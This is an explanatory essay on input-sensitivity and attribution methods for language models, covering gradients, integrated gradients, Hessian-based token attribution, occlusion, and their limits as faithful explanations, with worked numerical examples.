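# Sensitivity measures for language models and their limits as explanations

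## How a language model produces text, and what a sensitivity measure records

Sensitivity measures are methods for finding which parts of its input a language model responds to. An analyst changes part of the input, for instance by deleting a word, and records how much the output changes. People usually treat the resulting scores as an explanation, assuming that the words with large scores are the ones that mattered. Engineers use the scores to debug wrong answers, and auditors use them to look for reliance on details that should be irrelevant, such as a person's name in a request for legal advice. How well the scores support such explanations depends a good deal on how a model produces text.

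### From a prompt to an answer

A language model works on units of text called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read and write, often tens of thousands or more. The model first replaces each input token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on these numbers, and it produces one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

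Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses a prompt short enough to follow by hand: Translate to French: "The dog is black." The model answers "Le chien est noir." Suppose it has got as far as "Le chien est" and only three continuations are worth considering: "noir" (black) with a logit of 5, "brun" (brown) with 3 and "grand" (big) with 1. The logits are made up, as are the other figures for this prompt below. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities:

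$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_w \exp(z_w / T)}$$

Here z_v is the logit of token v, the sum runs over all tokens w, and T is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At T = 1 the three words get 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. At T = 2 the probabilities are more even, at 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, while at T = 0.5 "noir" gets 98.2%. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the token with the highest logit approaches 100%. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can give a different answer on each run.

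Each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next step. "Chien" is output at one step and input at the next, which makes it harder to describe the effect of "the input".

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_L \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at step t, L is the number of tokens and y_{<t} stands for the tokens before step t. Treat each French word as one token and ignore the full stop. If the four steps have probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.867, then the answer "Le chien est noir" has probability 0.67, and about two runs in three will give exactly that sentence. Most software adds up logarithms instead of multiplying, so the same answer has a log-probability of about −0.40.

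The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all complete answers to a prompt. It is much larger than the next-token distribution, which has one probability per vocabulary entry and can be computed in a single pass through the model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^18 possible answers of just four tokens, too many to list. Given access to the model's probabilities, one can calculate the probability of any particular answer. One can also draw a sample of answers, though it may not be representative.

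Confusing the distribution for the next word with the distribution over whole responses easily leads to wrong conclusions. Changing "black" to "white" in the prompt hardly moves the distribution for the first word, since "Le" is still the natural start. An analyst who looks only at that word will report that the colour makes no difference, even though most of the probability has moved from "Le chien est noir" to "Le chien est blanc".

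### Four choices behind every score

Nearly all sensitivity measures share one skeleton. Write x for the original input, x′ for the changed input, q for whatever the analyst reads off the output, and d for a way of comparing two such readings:

$$\text{sensitivity} = d\big(q(x),\, q(x')\big)$$

Computing a sensitivity measure requires choosing what to change, how much to change it, which output quantity to score, and how to compare the results with and without the change. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a similar scheme to classify 26 existing methods that remove parts of the input. It needs only three choices: how a method removes a feature, which model behaviour it analyses, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The size of the change hardly needed a separate entry because all of these methods simulate complete removal, but it does need one when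 a scheme also covers very small changes.

A sensitivity measure might change a word, a phrase, a whole instruction, or the embeddings themselves. Removing something is awkward because the model always needs some sequence of tokens to work on. Deleting "black" from "The dog is black." gives the model "The dog is.", which is a strange new sentence rather than the old one with a gap in it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty mathematically: a model supplies next-token probabilities given all the tokens so far, but does not directly supply the probability of a response with one prompt token missing.

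The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) compares two extremes, changing a feature very slightly and switching it off entirely. The mathematics of very small changes is well understood and needs no reference value, but the results apply only to hypothetical inputs almost identical to the real one. Switching a feature off answers a more natural question, but it requires a decision about what "off" means and a lot more computation. Small changes are even harder to use with text, because there is nothing between one token and the next. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) define the sensitivity of a token as the change in the output distribution divided by the size of the change to the token, as that size shrinks to zero. Since they can't take this limit with real tokens, they use the smallest change available, which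 is to swap a token for its nearest neighbour in embedding space, perhaps "black" for "dark".

The output quantity is the target score, which can be a logit, a probability or a log-probability, for one token or a whole answer. If the target score is a single number, the analyst can compare two values by subtraction. Comparing distributions or texts requires a measure of distance or similarity instead. A distance is never negative, so unlike subtraction, it shows that the output changed but not in which direction.

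*DeltaTrace* (2026), a recent method for models that write out their reasoning, is a good example because it states all four decisions. It completely masks a chosen set of prompt tokens at the same time. It keeps the model's original response fixed and scores how probable a chosen span of that response is. Then it subtracts the score under the masked prompt from the score under the original one, so a positive difference means the masking made the span less likely. Changing any one of these decisions can change the number that the same word gets in the same prompt. The paper on the software library *Interpreto* (2025) warns that similar scores from different methods can also mean different things.

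The gradient measures how a score responds to very small changes in the input. If one of the numbers in the embedding of "black" changes slightly, a target score such as the log-probability of "noir" changes slightly too. The slope is the change in the score divided by the change in the number, as the change in the number shrinks towards zero. A slope of 3 means that raising the number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each number in each embedding. It is attractive because it takes little computation. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that one or a few passes forward and backward through the model give the slopes for every input feature, while changing the features one at a time takes at least one run per feature. The calculation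 needs access to the model's internals, and a slightly changed embedding will usually correspond to no actual word.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, argue that existing measures cannot distinguish a real change in a model's behaviour from sampling noise, since two answers to the same prompt often differ. They propose comparing distributions of answers instead. Their criticism applies more to measures that compare freshly sampled answers than to those that use the log-probability of a fixed answer, which involves no random draw.

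### Effect, contribution and mechanism

Someone who asks why the model wrote "noir" may want to know a given word's effect, which is how much the output would change if that word changed. They may instead want to know the word's contribution, which is how much of the output it accounts for. Or they may want to know the mechanism, which is how the model computed the answer. People often confuse these questions, and the published scores make this easy to do, because a coloured heat map over the words of a prompt looks much the same whichever question it is meant to answer.

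*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between effect and contribution with a financial example. A person's capital in ten years is C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts put into two investments. An extra dollar adds $1.05 to the final capital if it goes into the first investment and $10 if it goes into the second, so the second has the larger effect. But if the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, but its own total requires $10,000.) Both rankings are correct, because effect concerns where to put the next dollar and contribution concerns where the final capital came from. Ancona and colleagues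 call effect "local" attribution and contribution "global" attribution. These names are unfortunate, since most of the literature uses "local" for explanations of one prediction and "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour across a dataset.

In this example the contributions add up to the output because the formula is linear. Language models are not linear, so the effects of their input words need not add up. Suppose "noir" has a probability of 0.87, and removing either "French" or "black" alone lowers it to almost zero. Each word then has an effect of about 0.87, and the two effects sum to about 1.74, twice the probability to be divided. Stating each word's contribution therefore requires a rule for dividing the 0.87. An equal split may well be sensible, but the analyst has to choose it.

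A feature's contribution is also a poor guide to how the output responds when that feature changes. Consider a model with a single input and the output x² − x, and compare the input x = 1 with a baseline of x = 0, the reference input that stands for "no information". The output is zero in both cases, so the contribution of x is zero, but the slope at x = 1 is 1, so changing x slightly does change the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods whose scores must sum to the difference between the output and its baseline value, and which treat features separately wherever the model does. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, qualify. For models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user who relies on such scores to infer how the output responds to a change in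 a feature cannot in general do better than random guessing. The paper cites a clinical-trial study that made this kind of inference when it took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The theorem is a worst-case result, so not every such inference is wrong, but the score alone does not justify it.

Inferring a model's mechanism from a sensitivity measure is even harder. Suppose one program doubles a number by multiplying it by two, and another adds the number to itself. Their outputs are the same for every input, so no measure based only on outputs can distinguish them. Similarly, in the translation prompt, a model might link "black" directly to "noir", or it might go through an internal representation of the colour that belongs to neither language. Deleting "black" would ruin the answer in both cases, so the deletion doesn't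 show which process the model used. Mechanistic interpretability addresses this question directly by trying to reverse-engineer a model's internal workings into algorithms people can understand.

Zhang and colleagues argue that these fields apply much the same techniques to different things. Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how its output would differ if a particular example had been missing from its training data. Activation patching replaces an activation, one of the intermediate values the model computes, with its value from another run and records how the output changes. The subject here is changes to the input.

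### Post-hoc explanation and faithfulness

These scores are post-hoc explanations, meaning that the analyst computes them for a model that already exists. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that such techniques apply broadly because they don't require modifying or retraining the model. The alternative is to design a model whose workings people can follow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that "inherently interpretable" is also only a claim until someone tests it.

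Both cases concern faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it should be kept separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. The explanations would be useful and often plausible, but they would not reflect how the model reached its answers. Asking people to rate explanations does not establish faithfulness either, because anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

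Problems with sensitivity measures usually come from how people interpret the measurements. The statement "The probability of 'noir' fell from 0.87 to 0.02 when 'black' was removed" records the results of two runs, and it is true unless there was a programming error. Questions of faithfulness arise when someone uses such results to make a claim about the computation. If "dog" has a score near zero, for instance, it is sound to say that removing it had little effect on the probability of "noir", but not to conclude that "dog" played no part in the computation.

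Jacovi and Goldberg also think that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it is wrong. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. For example, a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

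## Gradients and integrated gradients

### From a backward pass to one score per token

To compute a gradient, the software runs the model forward on the prompt and reads the target score, such as the logit of "noir". It then works backwards through the arithmetic, one operation at a time, using the chain rule from calculus. If the score rises by 2 for each unit increase in some intermediate value, and that value rises by 3 for each unit increase in a number in an embedding, then the score rises by 6 for each unit increase in that number.

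One backward pass gives each token a list of slopes, one for each number in its embedding, and there are often thousands. A heat map needs one number per token, so the analyst has to condense the list. One common way is to take its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. People usually call scores of this kind saliency. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the norm measures how much the score could change, per unit of change in the token's embedding, if the embedding moved very slightly in the most effective direction. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the word made "noir" more or less likely. Another common method, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products. The result can be negative.

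The gradient norm and gradient times input can disagree badly. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and "black" had the embedding (2, −1) with slopes (0.5, 1.5), while "dog" had the embedding (3, 1) with slopes (0.4, 0.2). The gradient norms are 1.58 for "black" and 0.45 for "dog", while gradient times input gives −0.5 for "black" and 1.4 for "dog". Both sets of scores come from the same backward pass but would produce very different heat maps.

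Gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to all zeros, assuming the slopes stay the same the whole way. In a linear formula the slopes are constant, so multiplying slopes by amounts gives the exact contributions in the investment example of Ancona and colleagues. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) generalises this by showing that, for a sufficiently smooth model, any method that meets three common requirements must equal gradient times input plus a remainder, which disappears if the model is linear. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses its own rules to pass the output back through the layers, but *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that the method's basic form reduces to gradient times input in networks built from ReLUs, a common component that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into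 zero.

For a language model the remainder can be large, because the slopes change on the way to zero.

### Why a slope does not explain the output

Gradient scores were in use before they were applied to text. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists earlier applications, under the name "sensitivity analysis", in medical diagnosis, ecology and the prediction of which chemicals cause mutations. It also explains that the scores divide up the steepness of the function, not the value of its output. In the usual version, each input's score is its squared slope, and these squares add up to the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steep the function is at that point.

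*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes the same point about images. A heat map made from gradients shows which pixels to change to raise or lower the model's score for the predicted class. For the translation prompt, it shows which words' embeddings to change slightly to make "noir" more or less likely. This can be useful to know, but it is a very local effect, in the sense of the previous section, and doesn't explain how "noir" came to be likely.

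The difference is starkest where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a model with one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

At x = 0 the output is 1 − 1 = 0. It rises at the same rate as x until both reach 1, then stays at 1. The slope at x = 2 is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input, even though x is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, a mismatch known as the saturation problem.

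A language model's output can flatten in a similar way. The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). For "noir" at p = 0.867 this is about 0.12, but at p = 0.999 it is only about 0.001. A word that made the model nearly certain can therefore get a tiny gradient. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids this flattening, though there may be other flat regions deeper in the network.

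The zero gradient at x = 2 is correct, because small changes to x there don't change the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) accepts the zero and attributes the output to the constants inside the model. In this example, the whole output of 1 is attributed to the leading constant "1" in the formula. This is a reasonable description of the function near x = 2, where it equals 1 everywhere. Attributing the output to x instead requires comparing x = 2 with another value of x that gives a different output.

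### Adding up the slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, makes that comparison explicit. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, moves from it to the real input x in a straight line, and averages the slopes met on the way. The score of the i-th input number is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

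where F is the target score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. As *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out, plain saliency uses only the gradient at α = 1, which is exactly where the function may have gone flat.

In the saturation example, take 0 as the baseline. On the way from 0 to 2 the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. The agreement is no accident. For functions without jumps the scores always satisfy

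$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This identity, called completeness, is the fundamental theorem of calculus applied to a path. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding, and the token scores add up to the target score on the real prompt minus the target score on the baseline.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With 5 points the example gives 0.8, and with 25 it gives 0.96. With a single point at the real input and a baseline of zero, the calculation is gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the right total, and to use more points if they don't.

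Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller along the straight path, so integrated gradients gives it the entire output of 1. Another rule, which raises the inputs one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each input one half. Both rules come from economics, where people used them to share the cost of a joint project. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that among methods that follow a single path, the straight line is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. They still concede that preferring either answer in this example seems "somewhat subjective".

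"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires that two networks with the same output on every input get the same scores, however differently they compute it. The paper calls this implementation invariance, and it is sensible if the scores are meant to describe how outputs depend on inputs. But it means that integrated gradients can't distinguish the two doubling programs of the previous section. Although computing gradients requires full access to a model's internals, the method is designed to discard information about the model's mechanism, and the paper acknowledges that it does not address "the logic employed by the network".

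Integrated gradients can still be useful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they require. As expected, the phrase "how many" got high scores for numeric answers. But in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. That looks like an accident of the training data, which a developer could investigate by trying other names.

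### Baselines and paths for text

A black picture is a natural baseline for images because it is a valid input and shows nothing, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting every embedding to zero. They admit that this matches no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so the zero vector can be seen as the limiting case of an unimportant word. An analyst could also use an average embedding or a padding token. Each choice changes what the scores mean, because the scores divide up the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. In the one-input example, x gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5.

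Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, using a model whose output is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2). With (0, 0) as the input and (−1, −1) as the baseline, the function is flat along the entire path, so both scores are zero, even though raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. They present this as a failure of integrated gradients, but the method seems rather to measure something different. It divides up the difference in output between the baseline and the input, which here is zero. The example is another case of a contribution being a poor guide to an effect. Still, a user who sees a heat map of zeros will probably not make that distinction.

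The path is a separate problem. Halfway along it, every embedding in the prompt has half its normal size, and such a sequence corresponds to no text. The model was not trained on anything like it, so its gradients there might reflect arbitrary behaviour that never occurs on real prompts. Integrated gradients gives them the same weight as the gradients near the real input.

Two methods designed for language models change the path. Discretized integrated gradients, by Sanyal and Ren (2021), replaces the straight line with a path whose intermediate points lie close to the embeddings of real words, which the model was trained on. The words at an intermediate point may not form a sensible sentence, however. Sequential integrated gradients, by Enguehard (2023), scores each word by moving only that word from the baseline to its real embedding and leaving the rest of the sentence intact. Nguyen cites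 both as evidence that a different path changes the scores.

The sequential version moves only one word at a time, so by the completeness identity that word's score (before any rescaling) equals the target score on the real prompt minus the target score with that word set to the baseline. Two forward runs would give the same number without any gradients. The scores also no longer divide a single total among the words. If "noir" depends on both "French" and "black", as supposed earlier, each of those two words gets nearly the whole probability, whereas ordinary integrated gradients would divide roughly that amount among all the words. The sequential method avoids unnatural intermediate prompts, but it largely measures the effect of removing a word rather than the word's contribution.

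### When the model switches experts

The completeness identity holds for functions without jumps, but some language models have jumps. A mixture-of-experts model replaces certain layers with many parallel blocks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and keeps only the few with the highest scores. The model then blends their outputs using weights that depend on those scores. The weights change smoothly as the embeddings change, but the output can jump when a small change in the embeddings makes the router swap one expert for another.

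Nguyen tested how this affects integrated gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, an openly available model of this kind. The prompts were 60 factual questions, the baseline was all zeros, and the target score was the logit of each token in the model's answer. Nguyen measured the completeness residual, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the target score, as a percentage of that change. In one condition, the router chose experts again at every point on the path. The median residual was 56% with 20 points, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. In the other condition, the experts chosen for the real prompt stayed fixed along the whole path, and only the blending weights could vary. The median residual was 37% with 50 points and 17% with 200. Fixing the experts gave a lower residual for all 60 questions with 50 points and for 57 of them with 200.

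A small example shows how a jump breaks the identity. Let the output equal x when x is below 1, and x + 1 otherwise. Moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 everywhere except at the jump itself, so integrated gradients gives a score of 2 and misses a third of the change. Using more points won't help, because the slope is 1 at those points too. In the language model, the router's scores shift as the embeddings grow from zero to their real values. At some point one expert's score overtakes another's and the output jumps, but the gradients on either side don't reflect the jump.

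Missed jumps probably don't explain the whole residual. Alone, they would leave a steady residual, as they do in the small example, but the measured one rose and then fell. Freezing the routing also removed these jumps, yet 17% remained. Some of the error presumably comes from using too few points on a very uneven function. It doesn't seem to be a programming error, since Nguyen's code gave almost exact results on a linear model. Pilot runs on two other models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral-8x7B, showed the same general pattern. Nguyen also tried a model that writes by filling in masked positions over several rounds, in an order fixed in advance. Its residual fell from 97% with one point to 18% with 256, but this model differs from the first in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause.

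Freezing the choice of experts corrects part of the arithmetic, but the scores then describe a model that would have used the same experts whatever the prompt. If "black" matters partly because it sends the computation to a different expert, the scores leave out that part of its influence.

The scores can still be useful when completeness fails. When Nguyen removed tokens in the order of their scores, the ranking beat random rankings for 91% of the answer tokens, and its performance was only weakly related to the size of the residual. A large residual may be acceptable to an analyst who needs to know which words matter most, but it is not acceptable to one who wants to report that a word accounts for 30% of the score.

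### Adding second derivatives

Integrated gradients deals with changing slopes by sampling many of them. Hessian-enhanced token attribution (HETA), the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, tries to measure the change of slope directly. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which records how much the slope for each embedding number changes as each of the numbers changes. It is far too large to write down: a prompt of 500 tokens with 4,000 numbers each would need about 4 × 10¹² entries. HETA estimates what it needs by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, which is possible without ever forming the table. The score of token i is

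$$\text{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

S_i is the curvature estimate for the token. I_i measures how far the next-token distribution moves when the token is masked, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. M_i is the token's share of the information that can reach the target position through attention, the mechanism by which the model passes information between positions. The weights β and γ were both 0.5 in the main experiments. There is no deep reason for adding the curvature and the divergence together. Curvature depends on the scale of the embeddings and the divergence doesn't, so the balance between them depends partly on that scale.

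The theoretical case for curvature rests on a bound. Suppose an analyst masks some words and then uses the gradient at the masked prompt to predict how much the log-probability g will rise when the words return. Let ΔX be the resulting change in the embeddings. If g is smooth enough, the error of the prediction is

$$\text{error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta X^{\top} H(\xi)\, \Delta X\right| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert H(\xi)\rVert\,\lVert \Delta X\rVert^2$$

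where H(ξ) is the Hessian at some point between the two prompts and its norm is the strongest curvature there in any direction. With g(x) = x² and a move from 0 to 1, the gradient at 0 predicts no change, the real change is 1, and the formula gives ½ × 2 × 1² = 1. For similar curvature, a change twice as large can produce an error four times as large. Gradients are therefore reliable for small nudges and much less so for the removal of whole words, which is what people usually have in mind when they read a heat map. The bound concerns a gradient taken at a single point. It is no argument against integrated gradients, which follows the slope as it changes.

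Pramanik and colleagues also claim that the error must be at least ½μ‖ΔX‖² if the curvature has a magnitude of at least μ along each of its principal directions. This is false as stated, because upward and downward curvature can cancel. For g = x₁² − x₂², moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves g at zero, as the gradient predicts, so the error is zero, but the claimed minimum is 2. The bound does hold when all the curvature has the same sign.

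Second derivatives may not help in the flat regions that motivated the method. They are also zero in the saturation example at x = 2 and in the max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2) example at (0, 0), since a flat function has neither slope nor curvature. Smooth versions of these functions do only slightly better, because far into the flat part the curvature is about as small as the slope. HETA avoids this problem through its masking term, which uses no derivatives. The curvature estimate also uses only the part of the Hessian that belongs to the token itself, so it omits interactions between different tokens, even though the paper gives them as a reason for using the Hessian.

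On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, HETA's reported score on a test called Soft-NC was 10.3, far above the 2.05 for the best competing method in that comparison and 1.87 for integrated gradients. Soft-NC perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how the output distribution shifts. The prompts came from LongRA, a dataset that places distracting sentences between two related words. HETA's lead was much smaller on a conventional test that deletes the highest-scoring tokens first. With the same model and dataset, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for a method called GiLOT and 0.52 for integrated gradients. HETA can be expected to have some advantage on any test that perturbs or deletes tokens, because the method itself measures what happens when a token is masked.

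Pramanik and colleagues also built 2,000 test paragraphs, each with a story passage followed by a scientific sentence that contains the answer to a question. Two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, marked the tokens that matter in the scientific sentence, and two human experts who checked 200 cases largely agreed with them. A method's result on this test is the share of attribution on the marked tokens minus the share on the story. HETA's reported results range from 4.25 to 5.10, depending on the model. But HETA's attribution scores are never negative and the paper normalises them to sum to one, so the result as defined can't exceed 1. Either the published figures use a different scale or there is an error, so relying on them would be unwise.

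The experiments that remove one component at a time are more informative. One test swaps internal values from a context that contains the evidence into one that doesn't, and checks whether a token from the evidence now appears among the five highest-scoring tokens. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 77% without the Hessian term, 73% without the masking term, and 70% without the attention term. The Hessian term, which measures curvature and gives the method its name, seems to help, but removing it did the least damage on all six measures in that comparison.

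### Cost and access

Plain gradients take very little compute. In one example, Liu and colleagues timed the forward pass at 0.069 seconds and the backward pass at 0.027 on a single workstation graphics card. The backward pass is that fast because it computes gradients only for the embeddings, not for the model's parameters. Integrated gradients repeats both passes at every point on the path. With 200 points, explaining all the tokens of a 16-token answer takes 3,200 forward and backward passes, although the software can process many of them together. HETA needs the random Hessian products and a separate masked run for every token. Pramanik and colleagues report that it takes 1,230 seconds on GPT-J for 1,000 prompts of 2,048 tokens, or 580 seconds with approximations that lose a little accuracy.

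Integrated gradients takes more computation than gradient times input but doesn't reliably give better results. Liu and colleagues compared gradient times input with 20-point integrated gradients on six small language models and two datasets. They zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. Gradient times input was clearly better in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and clearly worse in one, and the two methods were within 0.01 of each other in the other five. For example, on Gemma-3 1B, using passages whose last word depends on distant context, gradient times input scored −1.56 and integrated gradients scored −0.69, where lower is better and random choice scored −0.42. Twenty points is at the bottom of the recommended range, so a more careful calculation might have done better, but it would also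 have taken many times more computation.

None of these methods is available to someone who can only use a model through an API, the interface through which a company's customers send prompts and receive answers. A backward pass needs the model's weights and the intermediate values from the forward pass, which stay on the company's servers. An ordinary API returns only text and perhaps the log-probabilities of a few tokens. The user also cannot estimate a gradient by changing the input very slightly and measuring the change in the score, because the API accepts only whole tokens. The user can easily compute gradients on an open model, but these explain the open model rather than the one behind the API. To measure the API model's sensitivity, the user has to change words in the prompt and send it again.

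## Removing or replacing one word at a time

The simplest way to do this is called occlusion. The analyst changes one token in the prompt, runs the model again and records how far the target score falls. If f(y | x) is the probability of the answer y given the prompt x, the score of token i is

$$s_i = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where x with the subscript \i is the prompt without that token. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, call the version that deletes the token leave-one-out. The analyst needs nothing from the model except the probability of the answer.

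### Deletion, masking and substitution

The formula leaves open what "without that token" means. Suppose a user asks, "The senior official approved the payment. Is she liable?", and the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.80. The analyst wants to know how much the word "senior" matters. These made-up figures show what four different changes might give:

| Change | New first sentence | Probability of "Yes" | Score of "senior" |
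|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The official approved the payment. | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Masking | The ____ official approved the payment. | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Substitution by an opposite | The junior official approved the payment. | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Substitution by a near synonym | The high-ranking official approved the payment. | 0.79 | 0.01 |

All four scores are correct. Deletion shows whether mentioning her rank matters at all. Masking shows what happens when the prompt indicates that a word is missing but not which one. Substituting "junior" shows whether a senior official gets a different answer from a junior one, which is probably what an auditor wants to know. Substituting "high-ranking" shows whether the choice of words matters when the rank stays the same.

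Deleting "senior" from "The senior official approved the payment" works well because removing an adjective usually leaves a sentence grammatical. Deleting "official" instead gives "The senior approved the payment", in which "senior" seems to mean an elderly person. The score for "official" would then include the effect of changing the meaning of "senior".

Masking avoids this, but it needs a symbol that means "unknown word", and most chat models were never trained on one. The analyst has to use a blank or an invented word instead, and the model will process it as part of the text. With a blank, the model might respond as if the text were a fill-in exercise or a badly completed form.

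### Inputs unlike the training text

A sentence with a missing word is unlike nearly all the text the model was trained on. The model's output may therefore change because the input is strange, even if the missing word was unimportant. This is called the out-of-distribution problem. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier of film reviews, which rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token, a symbol that normally fills unused space, lowered this to 0.890. Occlusion would give the comma a score of 0.089, even though the comma carries no information about the film.

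Feng and colleagues found that strange inputs often don't make models less confident, so an analyst can't assume a consistent drop in confidence and allow for it. In their input reduction experiment, they repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score until the next removal would have changed the model's prediction. To save time, they estimated importance with gradient times input, which identified the same words as actually removing each one. The models were small networks built for single tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or about a picture.

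Removing words one at a time shortened questions about a passage to 2.3 words on average. "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", yet the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. When people saw the shortened questions, their score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. Other people compared the shortened questions with versions cut to the same length by random deletion and preferred each about half the time.

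The leave-one-out scores may still have been correct in these results. One question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage gave practice grounds for two teams. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and the model stayed about 90% confident without it. The low score was correct because the model was neglecting the word that decides the answer. But the scores were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the removal of one word that hardly mattered according to its own score. A leave-one-out score measures a word's effect only when the rest of the prompt is unchanged, and it can miss the importance of words that duplicate each other.

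Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that for one particular trained model, the cause of a falling score is unambiguous: the analyst changed the input, and this changed the output. This is their reply to the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the fall reflects lost information or an unfamiliar input. The problem they identify is that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it may not. Suppose an analyst explains the predictions of a classifier trained on single words by replacing the word with a mask. Every score then depends on the model's output for the mask alone. Because the training data never included the mask, this output depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training.

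To see how much the method of removal matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of two classification tasks. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, in five different ways, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from the method. Replacing tokens with the mask token and hiding them from the model's attention mechanism worked best. Compared with the best method, accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower when tokens were cut out of the text and up to 10.5 points lower when their embeddings were set to zero. The mask token's good result may not carry over to today's chat models, because BERT and RoBERTa learned language by filling in masked words.

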